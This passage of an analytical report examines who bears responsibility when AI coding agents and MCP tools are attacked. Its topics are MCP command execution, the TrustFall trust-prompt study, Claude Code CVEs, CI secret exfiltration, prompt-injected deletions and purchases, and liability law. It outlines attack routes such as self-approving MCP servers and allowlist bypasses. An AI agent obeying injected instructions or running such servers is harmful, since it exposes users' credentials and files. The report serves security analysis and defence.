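|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol author (the MCP project, with Anthropic maintaining the kits) | The kits start whatever program the settings name | Accept only pre-approved commands, or require a "dangerous" setting | OX asked for both; Anthropic declined |
| Framework authors (LangChain, FastMCP) | Their code passes the settings on unchanged | Add their own restriction or warning | OX reported the problem; both called it expected |
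| Platform (LangFlow, Flowise, Windsurf) | Who or what could edit the settings | Keep outsiders away from the settings, or isolate the program | Anthropic and LangChain expected it to check untrusted values |
| Tool author | Often nothing, because the attack doesn't need a genuine tool | Nothing | Nothing |
| User | Usually the product's name, but not which kit it contains | Isolate the product or keep it off the public internet | OX advised updating, sandboxing and watching the agent's tool calls |

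Anthropic's answer is persuasive in LangFlow's case. The kit can't distinguish a setting that came from the computer's owner from one that came from a stranger on the internet, but LangFlow's developers could have checked. A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article argues that restricting the start command would be pointless if the attacker also supplies the server, because the harmful code could go there instead. This is true when someone installs a malicious tool, but not for LangFlow, where the attacker needed only the settings page.

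Flowise is harder for Anthropic to explain because its developers did check the settings. They permitted only certain programs and removed special characters. OX got past these checks in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands when given the right argument. The flyingpenguin post concludes that developers can't carry the responsibility Anthropic gives them. But one of OX's own proposals, a list of permitted programs inside the kits, could fail in the same way. A list of complete commands with fixed arguments would be harder to bypass.

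In April, Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, called the findings "a shocking gap" in basic AI infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reported. In May, he thought the problem looked more like applications failing to check their input than a bug in the protocol, according to Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*. He still considered it serious, because Anthropic's position leaves the fix to thousands of separate products, and some of them will get it wrong for years.

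That seems the most sensible reading. Developers made the first mistake in most of these products, but a default that leads many developers to the same mistake is worth changing, especially when a warning setting would be so easy to add. More than 32,000 code repositories depend on the Python kit, by the count in the flyingpenguin post, and OX's 200 projects would be under one per cent of that. Nobody knows how many of the others give outsiders access to the settings, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

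The replies to OX also show how each supplier passes responsibility to the next. Anthropic left the checking to developers, and LangChain, whose code sits between the kit and many finished products, left it to "the application author". Cursor's maker, which sells a finished product, replied that the user has to click "accept" before the agent can change its MCP settings. Windsurf's agent could make the change without any click. Of the coding tools in which OX found this problem, only Windsurf received a CVE for it.

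Tool authors also limit what they take responsibility for. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server that connects agents to Vault, HashiCorp's store for passwords and keys. It excludes weaknesses in the AI model and warns that a malicious server connected at the same time can override a trusted server's tools. These limits are fair because HashiCorp controls neither the model nor the other servers. Users choose the other servers, but they usually have no way to test how the servers affect one another.

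### After the OX report

The kits' basic behaviour has not changed much. Anthropic first added advice to use stdio adapters with caution. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol had a fuller policy. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves, because the stdio connection "is not a sandbox".

Vaughan (2026) wrote in *The MCP 2026-07-28 Release Candidate* that "nothing changes operationally" for local servers under that month's new specification. Cantina, a security company, has reproduced code from the official TypeScript kit that still starts the program named in the settings. The code does not use a shell, which makes it harder to smuggle in extra commands through special characters, but whoever controls the settings still chooses the program. However, the Model Context Protocol project lists the isolation of stdio programs, and security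 defaults shared by all the kits, as work for its specialist groups.

MCP's new specification gives developers more to check on remote servers because it no longer keeps track of a session between the agent and the server. Servers can instead give the agent a handle, a piece of text identifying the work in progress, which the agent sends back with later requests. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker who reads or inserts a handle through prompt injection could use it as a credential, so developers need to verify every request.

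The MCP project does repair the kits when it accepts that the flaw is in them. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that on 20 October the project published five advisories for the TypeScript kit, with patched versions. Servers that use only stdio were unaffected. Three of the five flaws, including one that could send one client's answers to another, require developers to change their own code or settings as well as install the update. Someone who connects an agent to an affected server generally can't see whether the server's developer has done so.

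## What a user agrees to by accepting a trust prompt

A developer who wants to try someone else's project usually downloads its repository, the folder containing its files and their history. If they start Claude Code in that folder, it shows a trust prompt: "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" A platform shows this kind of prompt once for a folder, tool or server, and if the user accepts, it may run what it finds there.

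Anthropic also uses the developer's answer to the trust prompt to sort vulnerability reports. If a program from the repository runs before the developer has answered, Anthropic treats this as a vulnerability and fixes it. Once the developer has accepted, Anthropic considers Claude Code to be working as designed when it runs the same program, even if the program steals passwords. This rule is based on the assumption that the developer knew what they were agreeing to.

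### One question instead of many

The convention comes from Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. VS Code runs some of a project's files for the user, such as build scripts and linters, which check code for mistakes. Before 2021, its developers added a separate prompt for each danger they learned of. Dias (2021), in *Workspace Trust*, calls this "a losing battle", because users kept meeting slightly different prompts and the developers kept finding new places that needed one. The developers replaced the prompts with a single question about the whole folder.

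VS Code asked whether the user trusted the folder's authors. Dias explains that the editor can't tell whether code is malicious, but the user knows whether it came from their employer, a friend or a stranger. A user who answered no could still read and edit the files in Restricted Mode, which turns off the features that might run the project's code.

The VS Code team had first tried opening each folder in Restricted Mode and asking for trust only when a feature needed it. In user studies, people ignored the notification, assumed they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. The team therefore chose a dialog that appeared immediately and blocked everything else until the user answered.

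Makers of coding agents adopted the upfront question, but VS Code has since dropped it as the default. In its June release notes, Visual Studio Code (2026) announced that new folders would open in Restricted Mode under a banner, so that people could look at the code before deciding whether to trust it. It also removed a "Trust Parent" button that users had clicked by mistake, trusting more folders than they intended. Restricted Mode now also turns off AI agents, according to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*. Zed, another code editor, opens every project restricted too, because a project's settings may start MCP servers.

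### What TrustFall tested

*TrustFall*, a study by Utevsky that the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026, examines four coding agents that developers use in a terminal. It covers Claude Code in the most detail and confirms the same behaviour in Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI.

The test repository contained two small settings files, one that defined an MCP server and one that approved it on the user's behalf. When the user accepted the trust prompt, the agent platform started the server immediately, before the model had called any tool. The server ran without a sandbox and with the user's full privileges. It could read login keys and files from unrelated projects and keep a connection open to an attacker. The harmful code fitted inside the settings files, so someone searching the repository for suspicious scripts might not find any.

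Adversa compared the four prompts:

| Platform | Mentions MCP | Lists the servers | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI gives users the most information, but the repository's author chooses the names on its list. An attacker can call a server "linter", and few developers would question it.

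Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that a project's MCP settings could run code, and users could trust the folder with MCP turned off. Anthropic replaced that prompt with a more general question and a note that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "here" is misleading, because an MCP server can reach any file that the user can.

Anthropic accepted that Claude Code behaves this way and said that it should, so whether the attack works is not in dispute. The study doesn't show how often developers open hostile repositories or how many would have refused a more detailed prompt.

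### Before and after the click

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report as outside its threat model. By Utevsky's account, the company considers a yes to be consent to everything in the project's settings, including its MCP servers. It had already fixed three similar flaws, all of which took effect before the user had said yes:

| Flaw | What a malicious repository could do | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
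| CVE-2025-59536 | Run its own code | Before the user accepted | Fixed in version 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Obtain the user's Anthropic API key | Before the user accepted | Fixed in version 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Stop the trust prompt from appearing | No acceptance at all | Fixed in version 2.1.53 |
| TrustFall | Run its own code | After the user accepted | Declined |

CVE-2025-59536 has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, 2025). Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), who found it at the security company Check Point, describe their test in *Caught in the Hook*. They wrote settings that would open the calculator app, and the calculator appeared on top of Claude Code's trust prompt before they had answered it.

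They also found CVE-2026-21852, which let a repository change where Claude Code sent its requests. Each request included the user's API key, a credential that gives software access to a paid account. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* confirms that Claude Code sent these requests before showing the trust prompt. A thief could use the key to run up charges or read files that the user's whole team had stored with Anthropic.

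Accounts of the fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Claude Code now waits for the user's acceptance before sending anything, whereas Utevsky lists the address setting as blocked for repositories. If Claude Code only waits, a repository might still be able to redirect the key after the user accepts.

The remaining CVE has a severity of 7.7. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026), a repository could make Claude Code skip the trust prompt by putting it into a mode with fewer permission checks.

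Preventing a project from running code before the user accepts the prompt takes continual work. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes more flaws of this kind, which Anthropic had patched by December 2025. Before showing the prompt, Claude Code ran a routine command in Git, the program that tracks a project's history. The project's own Git settings could make that command start another program. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running that command before the prompt, but Nizry found that it still ran several others, and one of them could be exploited too.

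Anthropic has sometimes acted on a reported flaw even though the user had accepted the trust prompt. In July 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported a flaw in hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. The prompt at the time said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected it to ask again before running anything. Instead, their hook ran without another prompt after they clicked "Yes, proceed". Anthropic accepted the report, published an advisory in August and fixed the problem by adding a stronger warning.

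Anthropic could have declined that report under the rule it applied to TrustFall, because the user had already agreed. Instead, it treated the inadequate prompt as the flaw. The stronger warning told users that a project's MCP settings could run commands, and it appears to be the one Anthropic later removed in version 2.1. This precedent supports Adversa's position better than most of the arguments in its study.

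### Whether the consent was informed

There is still a good case for Anthropic's position. Most developers who download a project intend to run it. As Dias pointed out in 2021, installing a project's dependencies or running its tests already executes its authors' code. A developer who was about to do that loses little if an MCP server starts a minute earlier. The user is also the only one who knows where the project came from, and can use that knowledge to answer a question about trust.

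Adversa accepts that Anthropic can decide where to put the trust boundary, but complains that users don't learn what they are agreeing to. Utevsky argues that a reasonable person would take "trust this folder" to refer to the code inside the folder, and wouldn't expect it to let programs read everything outside it.

This objection is strongest for people who open a project to find out whether it is safe. Agents are good at explaining unfamiliar code, so a cautious developer might well ask Claude Code what a project does before running any of it, but they have to trust the folder before they can ask. VS Code users can read the files in Restricted Mode, but without an agent's help.

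Utevsky also points out that Claude Code warns users more clearly about a different danger, a repository that tries to turn off the approval prompts for Claude's own actions. In that case, it shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" as the default. A repository that approves its own MCP server triggers no such warning, although the server can do harm without the model deciding anything. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence for one of them. This may explain why Anthropic sees no broken boundary, but not why users are told less about what is arguably the greater danger.

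A company can centrally prevent projects from approving their own servers. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that Adversa has seldom seen companies do this. He adds that the settings are hard to understand, especially for "vibe coders", who rely on AI to write most of their code.

### A project that changes after the click

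A user can be right to accept the trust prompt for a folder that later becomes unsafe. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a developer who maintains an open-source project and has told Claude Code to trust its folder. Months later, a stranger proposes a change. To review it, the maintainer switches the folder to the stranger's branch, a separate version of the files that includes the change, and opens Claude Code.

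In the test, the branch defined a new MCP server named after Playwright, a common tool for testing websites. Claude Code started the server without asking again. The attack didn't require the maintainer to type anything or sign in.

Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". Trusting a folder also covers whatever the user later brings into it, including other branches, and Anthropic noted that VS Code follows the same rule.

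The comparison with VS Code is accurate, but VS Code asked about authors because the user knows who they are, and that reason applies less well here. The maintainer answered truthfully about their own project, and the harmful settings came from someone else months later. As Immersive Labs points out, trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch anyone proposes for it.

Immersive Labs suggests that Claude Code record a fingerprint of each settings file that can run code, and show a new prompt naming the file if one changes. Immersive Labs admits that some people would click through it. Legitimate changes would also cause extra prompts, but most projects probably don't change these files often, so the inconvenience seems small compared with the danger.

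### When nobody sees the prompt

Many teams use a build system to automatically build and test each proposed change. Some also run Claude Code there to review the change. Nobody is present to answer a trust prompt, so Claude Code doesn't show one.

Utevsky found that Anthropic's official GitHub integration turned on a project's MCP servers automatically. An attacker would then only need to propose a change that defined a malicious server. In Adversa's demonstration, the server sent the build machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside address within seconds. Adversa had planted a fake secret among them to make the leak visible. What a real attacker could steal would depend on the credentials the team had given the machine.

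The team chose to run an agent on proposed changes and should expect some of them to be hostile, so Anthropic could argue that the team consented when it set up the review. But the team can't have judged whether to trust a change that nobody had written yet. Utevsky recommends running Claude Code only on branches that someone has already reviewed, which is safer but defeats much of the purpose of an automatic reviewer.

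### What changed between May and November

In November 2026, Anthropic's security documentation said that MCP servers in a project's settings "have their own approval prompt". The prompt probably isn't new, though the statement sounds like a response to TrustFall. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026), an unofficial copy of the release notes in Japanese, lists a March fix for a bug that silently enabled all of a project's servers on first use. Claude Code must already have had some way of approving them individually.

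TrustFall avoided that step by having the repository approve its own server. Anthropic's November guide to MCP says that a repository can't do this in an untrusted folder. But this protection ends when the user accepts the trust prompt, which is when the TrustFall attack begins, so a malicious repository may still be able to skip the separate approval prompt.

Most of the changes that clearly came after May affect what happens before a user accepts the trust prompt. From version 2.1.207, Claude Code applies approvals from one more kind of local settings file only after the user trusts the folder. In the autumn, two other features began checking for trust before they load or run anything, according to Anthropic's changelog. These repairs are useful, but they don't resolve the dispute over consent.

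The separate approval prompt also has exceptions. Claude Code loads a project's servers without asking when it runs non-interactively (as in a build system), when another program controls it through Anthropic's software kit, and in one mode where the user has turned off all permission prompts. Most cloud sessions skip the prompt too, but Anthropic runs these in isolated virtual machines, which limits the damage a server could do.

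Immersive Labs saw no separate approval prompt in August, even though it was using Claude Code interactively. This seems to conflict with the November documentation. The test branch may have approved its own server, or Anthropic may have changed the behaviour in the meantime.

Anthropic advises people to write their own MCP servers or use ones from providers they trust. It reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria, but it "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server". Someone who sees the approval prompt therefore can't assume that Anthropic has checked the server's security.

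### The checkbox in ChatGPT

OpenAI has changed how it describes the people who should connect their own tools. In mid-2026, its *ChatGPT Developer mode* described full MCP support as "powerful but dangerous" and "intended for developers who understand how to safely configure and test apps". Users had to turn on developer mode in the advanced settings.

By the autumn, users could add a custom MCP server without developer mode, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. For each server, ChatGPT shows a risk warning and the user ticks a box labelled "I understand and want to continue". OpenAI tells users to connect only to servers they trust and holds them responsible for vetting any third-party app they add to their workspace.

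The change in access is smaller than it sounds, because anyone on an eligible plan, including non-developers, could already turn on developer mode. In Business workspaces, only administrators and owners can create the new connections, and Enterprise administrators decide which of their colleagues may do so. A warning for each server is also better than a single switch for all of them. But OpenAI used to say who should use the feature, and now it has users tick a box to declare that they understand the risk. OpenAI can tell from the tick that users saw the warning, but not whether they understood it.

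The steps are also in an odd order. OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* has users tick the box before looking at the server's tools, so they have to say they understand before they know what the server can do. The harm is limited because they can still decide not to install the plugin after seeing the tools.

ChatGPT connects only to remote servers, so adding one doesn't start a program on the user's computer, unlike in TrustFall. ChatGPT may also ask for confirmation before an important action, and it blocks some especially risky ones.

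ChatGPT handles later changes better than Claude Code does. When an administrator approves a server for a company workspace, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of its tool list. If the server's developer changes the tools, an administrator has to review and publish the update before it takes effect. The copy covers only the tools' definitions, so the developer could still change what the server does when a tool is called.

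### When a yes could count as informed

At a minimum, a person has to see the prompt before anything runs. The build systems fail this test, and so did Claude Code before Anthropic fixed the three CVEs. The cases also suggest five conditions for the prompt itself:

1. The user learns that code will run and how far its access extends.
2. The user can see which tools will start.
3. The user can refuse those tools and carry on working.
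4. The user has to choose yes, because it isn't the default.
5. The platform asks again if the tools change.

In the table, "partly" means users learn of a risk but not its full extent. "Unknown" means neither Adversa nor Immersive Labs reported on the point.

| Prompt | Explains access | Shows the tools | Can refuse them | Yes isn't the default | Asks after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code before 2.1 | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
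| Claude Code in May 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Partly | Names only | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Cursor CLI | Partly | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| VS Code since June 2026 | Partly | No | Yes, but without agents | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT custom servers | Partly | After the warning | Yes | Yes | In company workspaces |

Claude Code's prompt in May was the worst, and Anthropic could improve it by borrowing from existing designs. Claude Code's own older prompt had a better warning and let users refuse MCP, Gemini CLI lists the servers, VS Code defaults to no, and ChatGPT has administrators review changes. Borrowing these features would mean longer and more numerous prompts, which VS Code's developers had good reason to worry about.

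Listing the servers is also of limited help, as is showing the exact command, which the MCP project requires for one-click installation. Immersive Labs describes settings whose command only downloads a package from a public registry, as the commands for many genuine MCP servers do. All the malicious code is in the package, so a developer could understand the whole command and still have no way to tell that it was an attack.

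## Contract terms and the legal limits on them

Platforms' terms of service usually make users bear the loss when a third-party tool turns out to be malicious. Courts can refuse to enforce some of those terms, and consumers in the EU and Britain have rights that no contract can remove.

### Who answers for what

Section 7 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, covers apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services such as a restaurant's booking site. Users are "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". OpenAI does not verify third-party apps, and it may review or remove them but is not obliged to. In capital letters, it tells users not to add an app unless they trust the underlying service and have read its terms and privacy policy.

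Section 14 covers Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. It makes users "responsible" for what a Dot does on their behalf, but omits the word "solely". Users have to set suitable limits, review the Dot's actions, monitor their accounts and take payment errors to the bank or payment provider. The omission of "solely" might help a user argue that OpenAI shares the blame, but section 14 doesn't list any duties that OpenAI could have neglected.

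Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make American users responsible for "all Actions" and disclaim liability for losses from third-party integrations. Microsoft's terms for the consumer version of Copilot (2025) make users solely responsible for the actions they request and any consequences. In Google's business contracts, the *Gemini Enterprise* terms make the customer solely responsible for configuring and supervising agents, and the *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* also make the customer decide whether an agent is fit for the job.

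Meta sets out its position in several documents. In March 2026, days after Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Moltbook revised its terms, Digital Today reported. The old terms described agents as responsible for their own posts, but the new ones make users solely responsible for "any actions or omissions" of their agents, according to *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*. Meta's general terms, archived in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, disclaim responsibility for what other people do or share. *Introducing Muse* (2026) announces some protection for purchases made with Muse, Meta's personal agent.

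| Company | Who answers for a third-party tool | For the agent's action | For a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | User | User | User, who takes errors to the bank or payment provider |
| Anthropic (US consumers) | User | User | No separate rule for agents' purchases |
| Google (businesses) | Customer authorises the access | Customer | No separate rule in the agent clause |
| Microsoft (Copilot consumers) | No separate rule | User | User, who takes disputes to the merchant or bank |
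| Meta | Meta disclaims other people's conduct and content | User (Moltbook) | Stripe's Link covers some problems with eligible purchases (Muse) |

None of these clauses mentions prompt injection, and small differences in wording could matter. Suppose an email with hidden instructions makes an agent delete a folder. Google's customers are responsible for "all actions they perform", which plainly includes the deletion. Microsoft's users are responsible for actions they requested, and they didn't request the deletion. OpenAI's terms refer to actions "you take" and actions a Dot takes "on your behalf", and it is similarly arguable whether these phrases cover the deletion. Under EU and British law, courts must read an ambiguous consumer term in the consumer's favour.

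Anthropic's contract with American users caps its total liability at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, even if Anthropic is at fault. Users also agree to indemnify the company, meaning they cover its costs if someone else brings a claim over their use of Claude. For example, if a user's agent forwarded a colleague's private messages to a stranger and the colleague sued Anthropic, the company could try to recover its costs from the user.

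Microsoft has a similar indemnity for Copilot, and its American users agree to binding arbitration and give up class actions. Few people would go through arbitration alone over a few hundred dollars, so companies can keep using a legally doubtful term for years without anyone challenging it.

### The developer's promises

Tool developers also accept obligations, but mostly to the platform. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), a developer promises that an app contains no malware and poses no security threat, takes sole responsibility for the app, and indemnifies OpenAI against claims. Anthropic requires developers who list tools in its directories to provide a similar indemnity and to investigate reports of vulnerabilities.

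OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore seek payment from the developer, while the user has accepted the tool at their own risk. A user who wants compensation from the developer has to rely on the developer's terms or on general law, and may recover little if the developer is anonymous, bankrupt or a criminal.

The directories can also give users more confidence than the contracts justify. In its directory policy, Anthropic promises initial and ongoing reviews to ensure that tools meet its standards for "safety, security, and compatibility". But its terms for developers say it is "not obligated to monitor" the tools it lists. Anthropic marks some connectors as "Verified" and explains that verification is not a security audit. It screens "Community" connectors less thoroughly, but once connected, they can have the same access as verified ones. Anthropic also makes every directory entry eligible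 for recommendation during a chat, when a user may be thinking about the task rather than who made the tool.

These statements are compatible because a company can do more checking than it promises. But a user who sees a check mark next to a recommended connector might reasonably expect Anthropic to accept some responsibility for it.

OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims that ChatGPT's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless they ignored its safety features or the output came from a third party's content. It could write a similar promise about security, for example to cover losses when an approval prompt fails to appear. The conditions would need care, but the existing indemnity shows that a company selling an agent can accept a limited risk.

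### How cloud providers divide the work

Cloud companies also make customers responsible for a lot, but they usually list their own duties too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this the shared responsibility model. AWS secures the buildings, hardware and software that run its services. A customer who rents a virtual machine updates its operating system, configures its firewall and controls who can log in. If the customer uses a managed storage service instead, AWS manages the operating system, but the customer still decides who can read the files.

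The split of responsibility depends on who can control each part. A similar list for agents might make the platform responsible for enforcing its sandbox, showing approval prompts reliably and telling users when a tool changes. The user would be responsible for choosing the tools, protecting their accounts and deciding which files the agent can reach. OpenAI's section 14 lists only the user's responsibilities.

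The cloud model sets out who should do what, but it doesn't compensate anyone, and cloud contracts limit the provider's liability. For years, AWS customers accidentally left private files open to the public, which was their responsibility under the model. In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access to new storage areas by default. AWS could prevent many of these mistakes with that one setting, although customers' formal duties hadn't changed.

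Customers can also depend on suppliers they never chose. In November 2025, an attacker stole data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. OpenAI's own systems weren't breached, but it notified users, stopped using Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for suppliers. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) argues that people extend their trust in a visible company to the suppliers behind it. The comparison with agent tools is imperfect because users choose many of those themselves, but it fits better when the platform recommends the tool.

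### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts the clearest limit on these contracts. Under Article 15, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a successful claim. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law.

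Lawyers disputed whether the old directive, which dates from 1985, covered software. The new one explicitly covers it, including AI systems and software used through the cloud. Victims have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered a type of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

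The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. If the malicious email made the agent delete family photographs that can't be recovered, the owner might have a claim. A freelancer who lost client files would not have one, because the directive excludes data used even partly for work. It also excludes leaks and purely financial losses, so it would not cover stolen passwords or an emptied bank account on their own, though a victim might have a claim under data protection or payment law.

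According to the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes that courts use to interpret it), a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the platform couldn't defend a defective agent just by showing that it had warned users about prompt injection. Courts also have to consider how other products used with the agent might foreseeably affect it. This could help a victim of LayerX's attack, in which two working tools became dangerous together. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability, although the user's own carelessness can. No court has yet decided how much resistance to hidden instructions the public is entitled to expect from an agent.

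A platform's liability for a defective third-party tool depends largely on whether the tool is within the platform's control. The developer of a defective commercial tool can be liable as its manufacturer. The platform can also be liable if it authorised or consented to the tool's integration, but the recitals exclude companies that merely make a connection technically possible or recommend certain brands. A connector built into the product is therefore probably within the platform's control, while an MCP server that the user adds by its web address probably is not. A tool that the platform reviews and lists in its directory is harder to classify. If courts treat review as consent, platforms might review fewer tools to avoid liability.

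The directive covers free software if it is supplied commercially, which can include supplying it in return for personal data. It excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software. Someone selling a hosted version of OpenClaw could therefore be liable for a flaw in it even if OpenClaw's volunteers were not.

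The directive treats software as a product but excludes information. A skill may contain only written instructions, so a court could reasonably classify it as either software or information.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers and doesn't itself compensate users. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more detail within 72 hours. It must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and it must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines.

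The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition doesn't depend on the maker's threat model, so a company can't avoid reporting a vulnerability just by calling the attack out of scope. The company could still argue that access the user knowingly granted is not a weakness in the product. Regulators would have to decide whether that argument holds for a malicious plugin or a successful prompt injection.

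Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and check the outside components they build in. A tool the user adds later is probably not such a component. The act covers installed apps and the remote services they depend on, but generally not services that people use only through a website.

Open-source projects that don't make money from their software are largely outside the act. Foundations and other organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some problems, but can't be fined under the act. Hosting code in a public repository doesn't by itself count as putting a product on the market.

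If a manufacturer breaks a safety-related requirement of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, an injured user can more easily establish a defect under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### Unfair terms

Anthropic's contracts show how much consumer law can change the wording. In its American terms, Anthropic excludes liability for damages "even if the damages are foreseeable". In its British terms, which have the same effective date, Anthropic accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses caused by its negligence or breach of contract. The British terms also preserve users' statutory rights, and their liability section has no indemnity like the one in the American terms. But they keep a general liability cap of £100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, and the same disclaimer of third-party integrations.

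Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides, contrary to good faith. Britain has a similar rule. A separate EU directive on digital content requires companies to supply software with the security that consumers can reasonably expect. It applies when the consumer pays money or, in most cases, provides personal data, but not to open-source software supplied without either. Whether the consumer can also claim damages depends on national law.

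Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 is unusually helpful to consumers who lose files. If a business supplies digital content that damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the business must repair it or pay compensation. The rule also covers free digital content supplied under a contract. It fits a downloaded agent more easily than a cloud service.

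Even without a disclaimer, the platform isn't automatically liable. The user still has to show that the platform broke some duty, and the platform may never have promised to check third-party tools. Public statements about security reviews could weaken that defence, because they affect what consumers reasonably expect.

American consumers have less protection from standard terms. Courts can refuse to enforce extremely one-sided contracts, and California doesn't let companies use a contract to avoid liability for their own fraud or wilful harm. But courts often enforce caps on liability for ordinary negligence.

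### When an agent spends money

American payment law protects consumers more strongly. If a malicious tool copies someone's card details and a thief uses them, the payment is unauthorised. A credit card holder owes at most $50. For debit cards and bank transfers, the limit is generally $50 or $500, depending on how quickly the customer reports a lost or stolen card or login. A customer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of it appearing on a bank statement can lose that protection for later transfers.

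If a user asks an agent to buy a tent and the agent chooses the wrong size, the payment is probably authorised, so the user has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

The law is much less clear when hidden text causes the agent to buy something the user never wanted. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, a payment is unauthorised if another person initiates it without the consumer's actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. There is an exception for payments initiated by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login. A bank could argue that this exception covers the agent. The user could reply that software is not a "person", and that the attacker initiated the payment and never received the login. For credit cards, a payment also counts as authorised if the person making it appeared to have permission, which may favour the bank.

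Target's terms for its AI shopping assistant treat every order the assistant places as authorised by the customer, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). Federal law prevents consumers from signing away their rights over debit payments and bank transfers. A bank might still use such a term as evidence that the customer gave the assistant permission.

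Meta has taken a friendlier approach to users with Muse. It says the agent asks before making a purchase, and that people who pay through Link, Stripe's payment service, get cover for lost or damaged items and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Users could reverse some unwanted orders this way, though the protection comes from Link rather than Meta. Meta's announcement doesn't promise to refund a payment caused by prompt injection.

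### A proposed American liability rule

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill had one Republican backer as of 4 December, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Such a rule could help a company whose server an agent attacked, but it might not help a user whose folder an agent deleted, because it is unclear whether the user counts as a third party. The rule is also aimed at the model's developer, who may have made neither the platform nor the tool.

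These laws therefore cover quite different parts of the problem:

| Law | Free software | Loss of data alone | Third-party add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, if supplied commercially | Yes, if destroyed or corrupted and not used for work | Developer; platform if it controls the integration |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Lighter duties or none for non-commercial open source | No compensation | Commercial developers have their own duties |
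| EU consumer contract rules | Often, if the user provides personal data | Depends on national law | Can strike out a disclaimer, but the user still needs a claim |
| UK Consumer Rights Act | Yes, for damage under a contract | Yes, if reasonable care would have prevented it | Usually the business that supplied the tool |
| US payment rules | Price of the software is irrelevant | No | Protect against unauthorised payments, whichever tool caused them |
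| SAFE AI Act draft | Unclear | Unclear | Covers the model's actions; liability for add-ons is unclear |

### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, but may not bother if someone else bears the loss.

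Suppose 100,000 people use an agent platform, and each year one in 1,000 loses $2,000 to a malicious tool. The total loss is $200,000 a year. Each user could spend half an hour a year checking their tools, which would cost $10 if their time is worth $20 an hour. The platform could instead build a sandbox.

| Illustrative precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user checks their tools, halving losses | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | −$900,000 |
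| Platform adds a sandbox, cutting losses by 60% | $60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |

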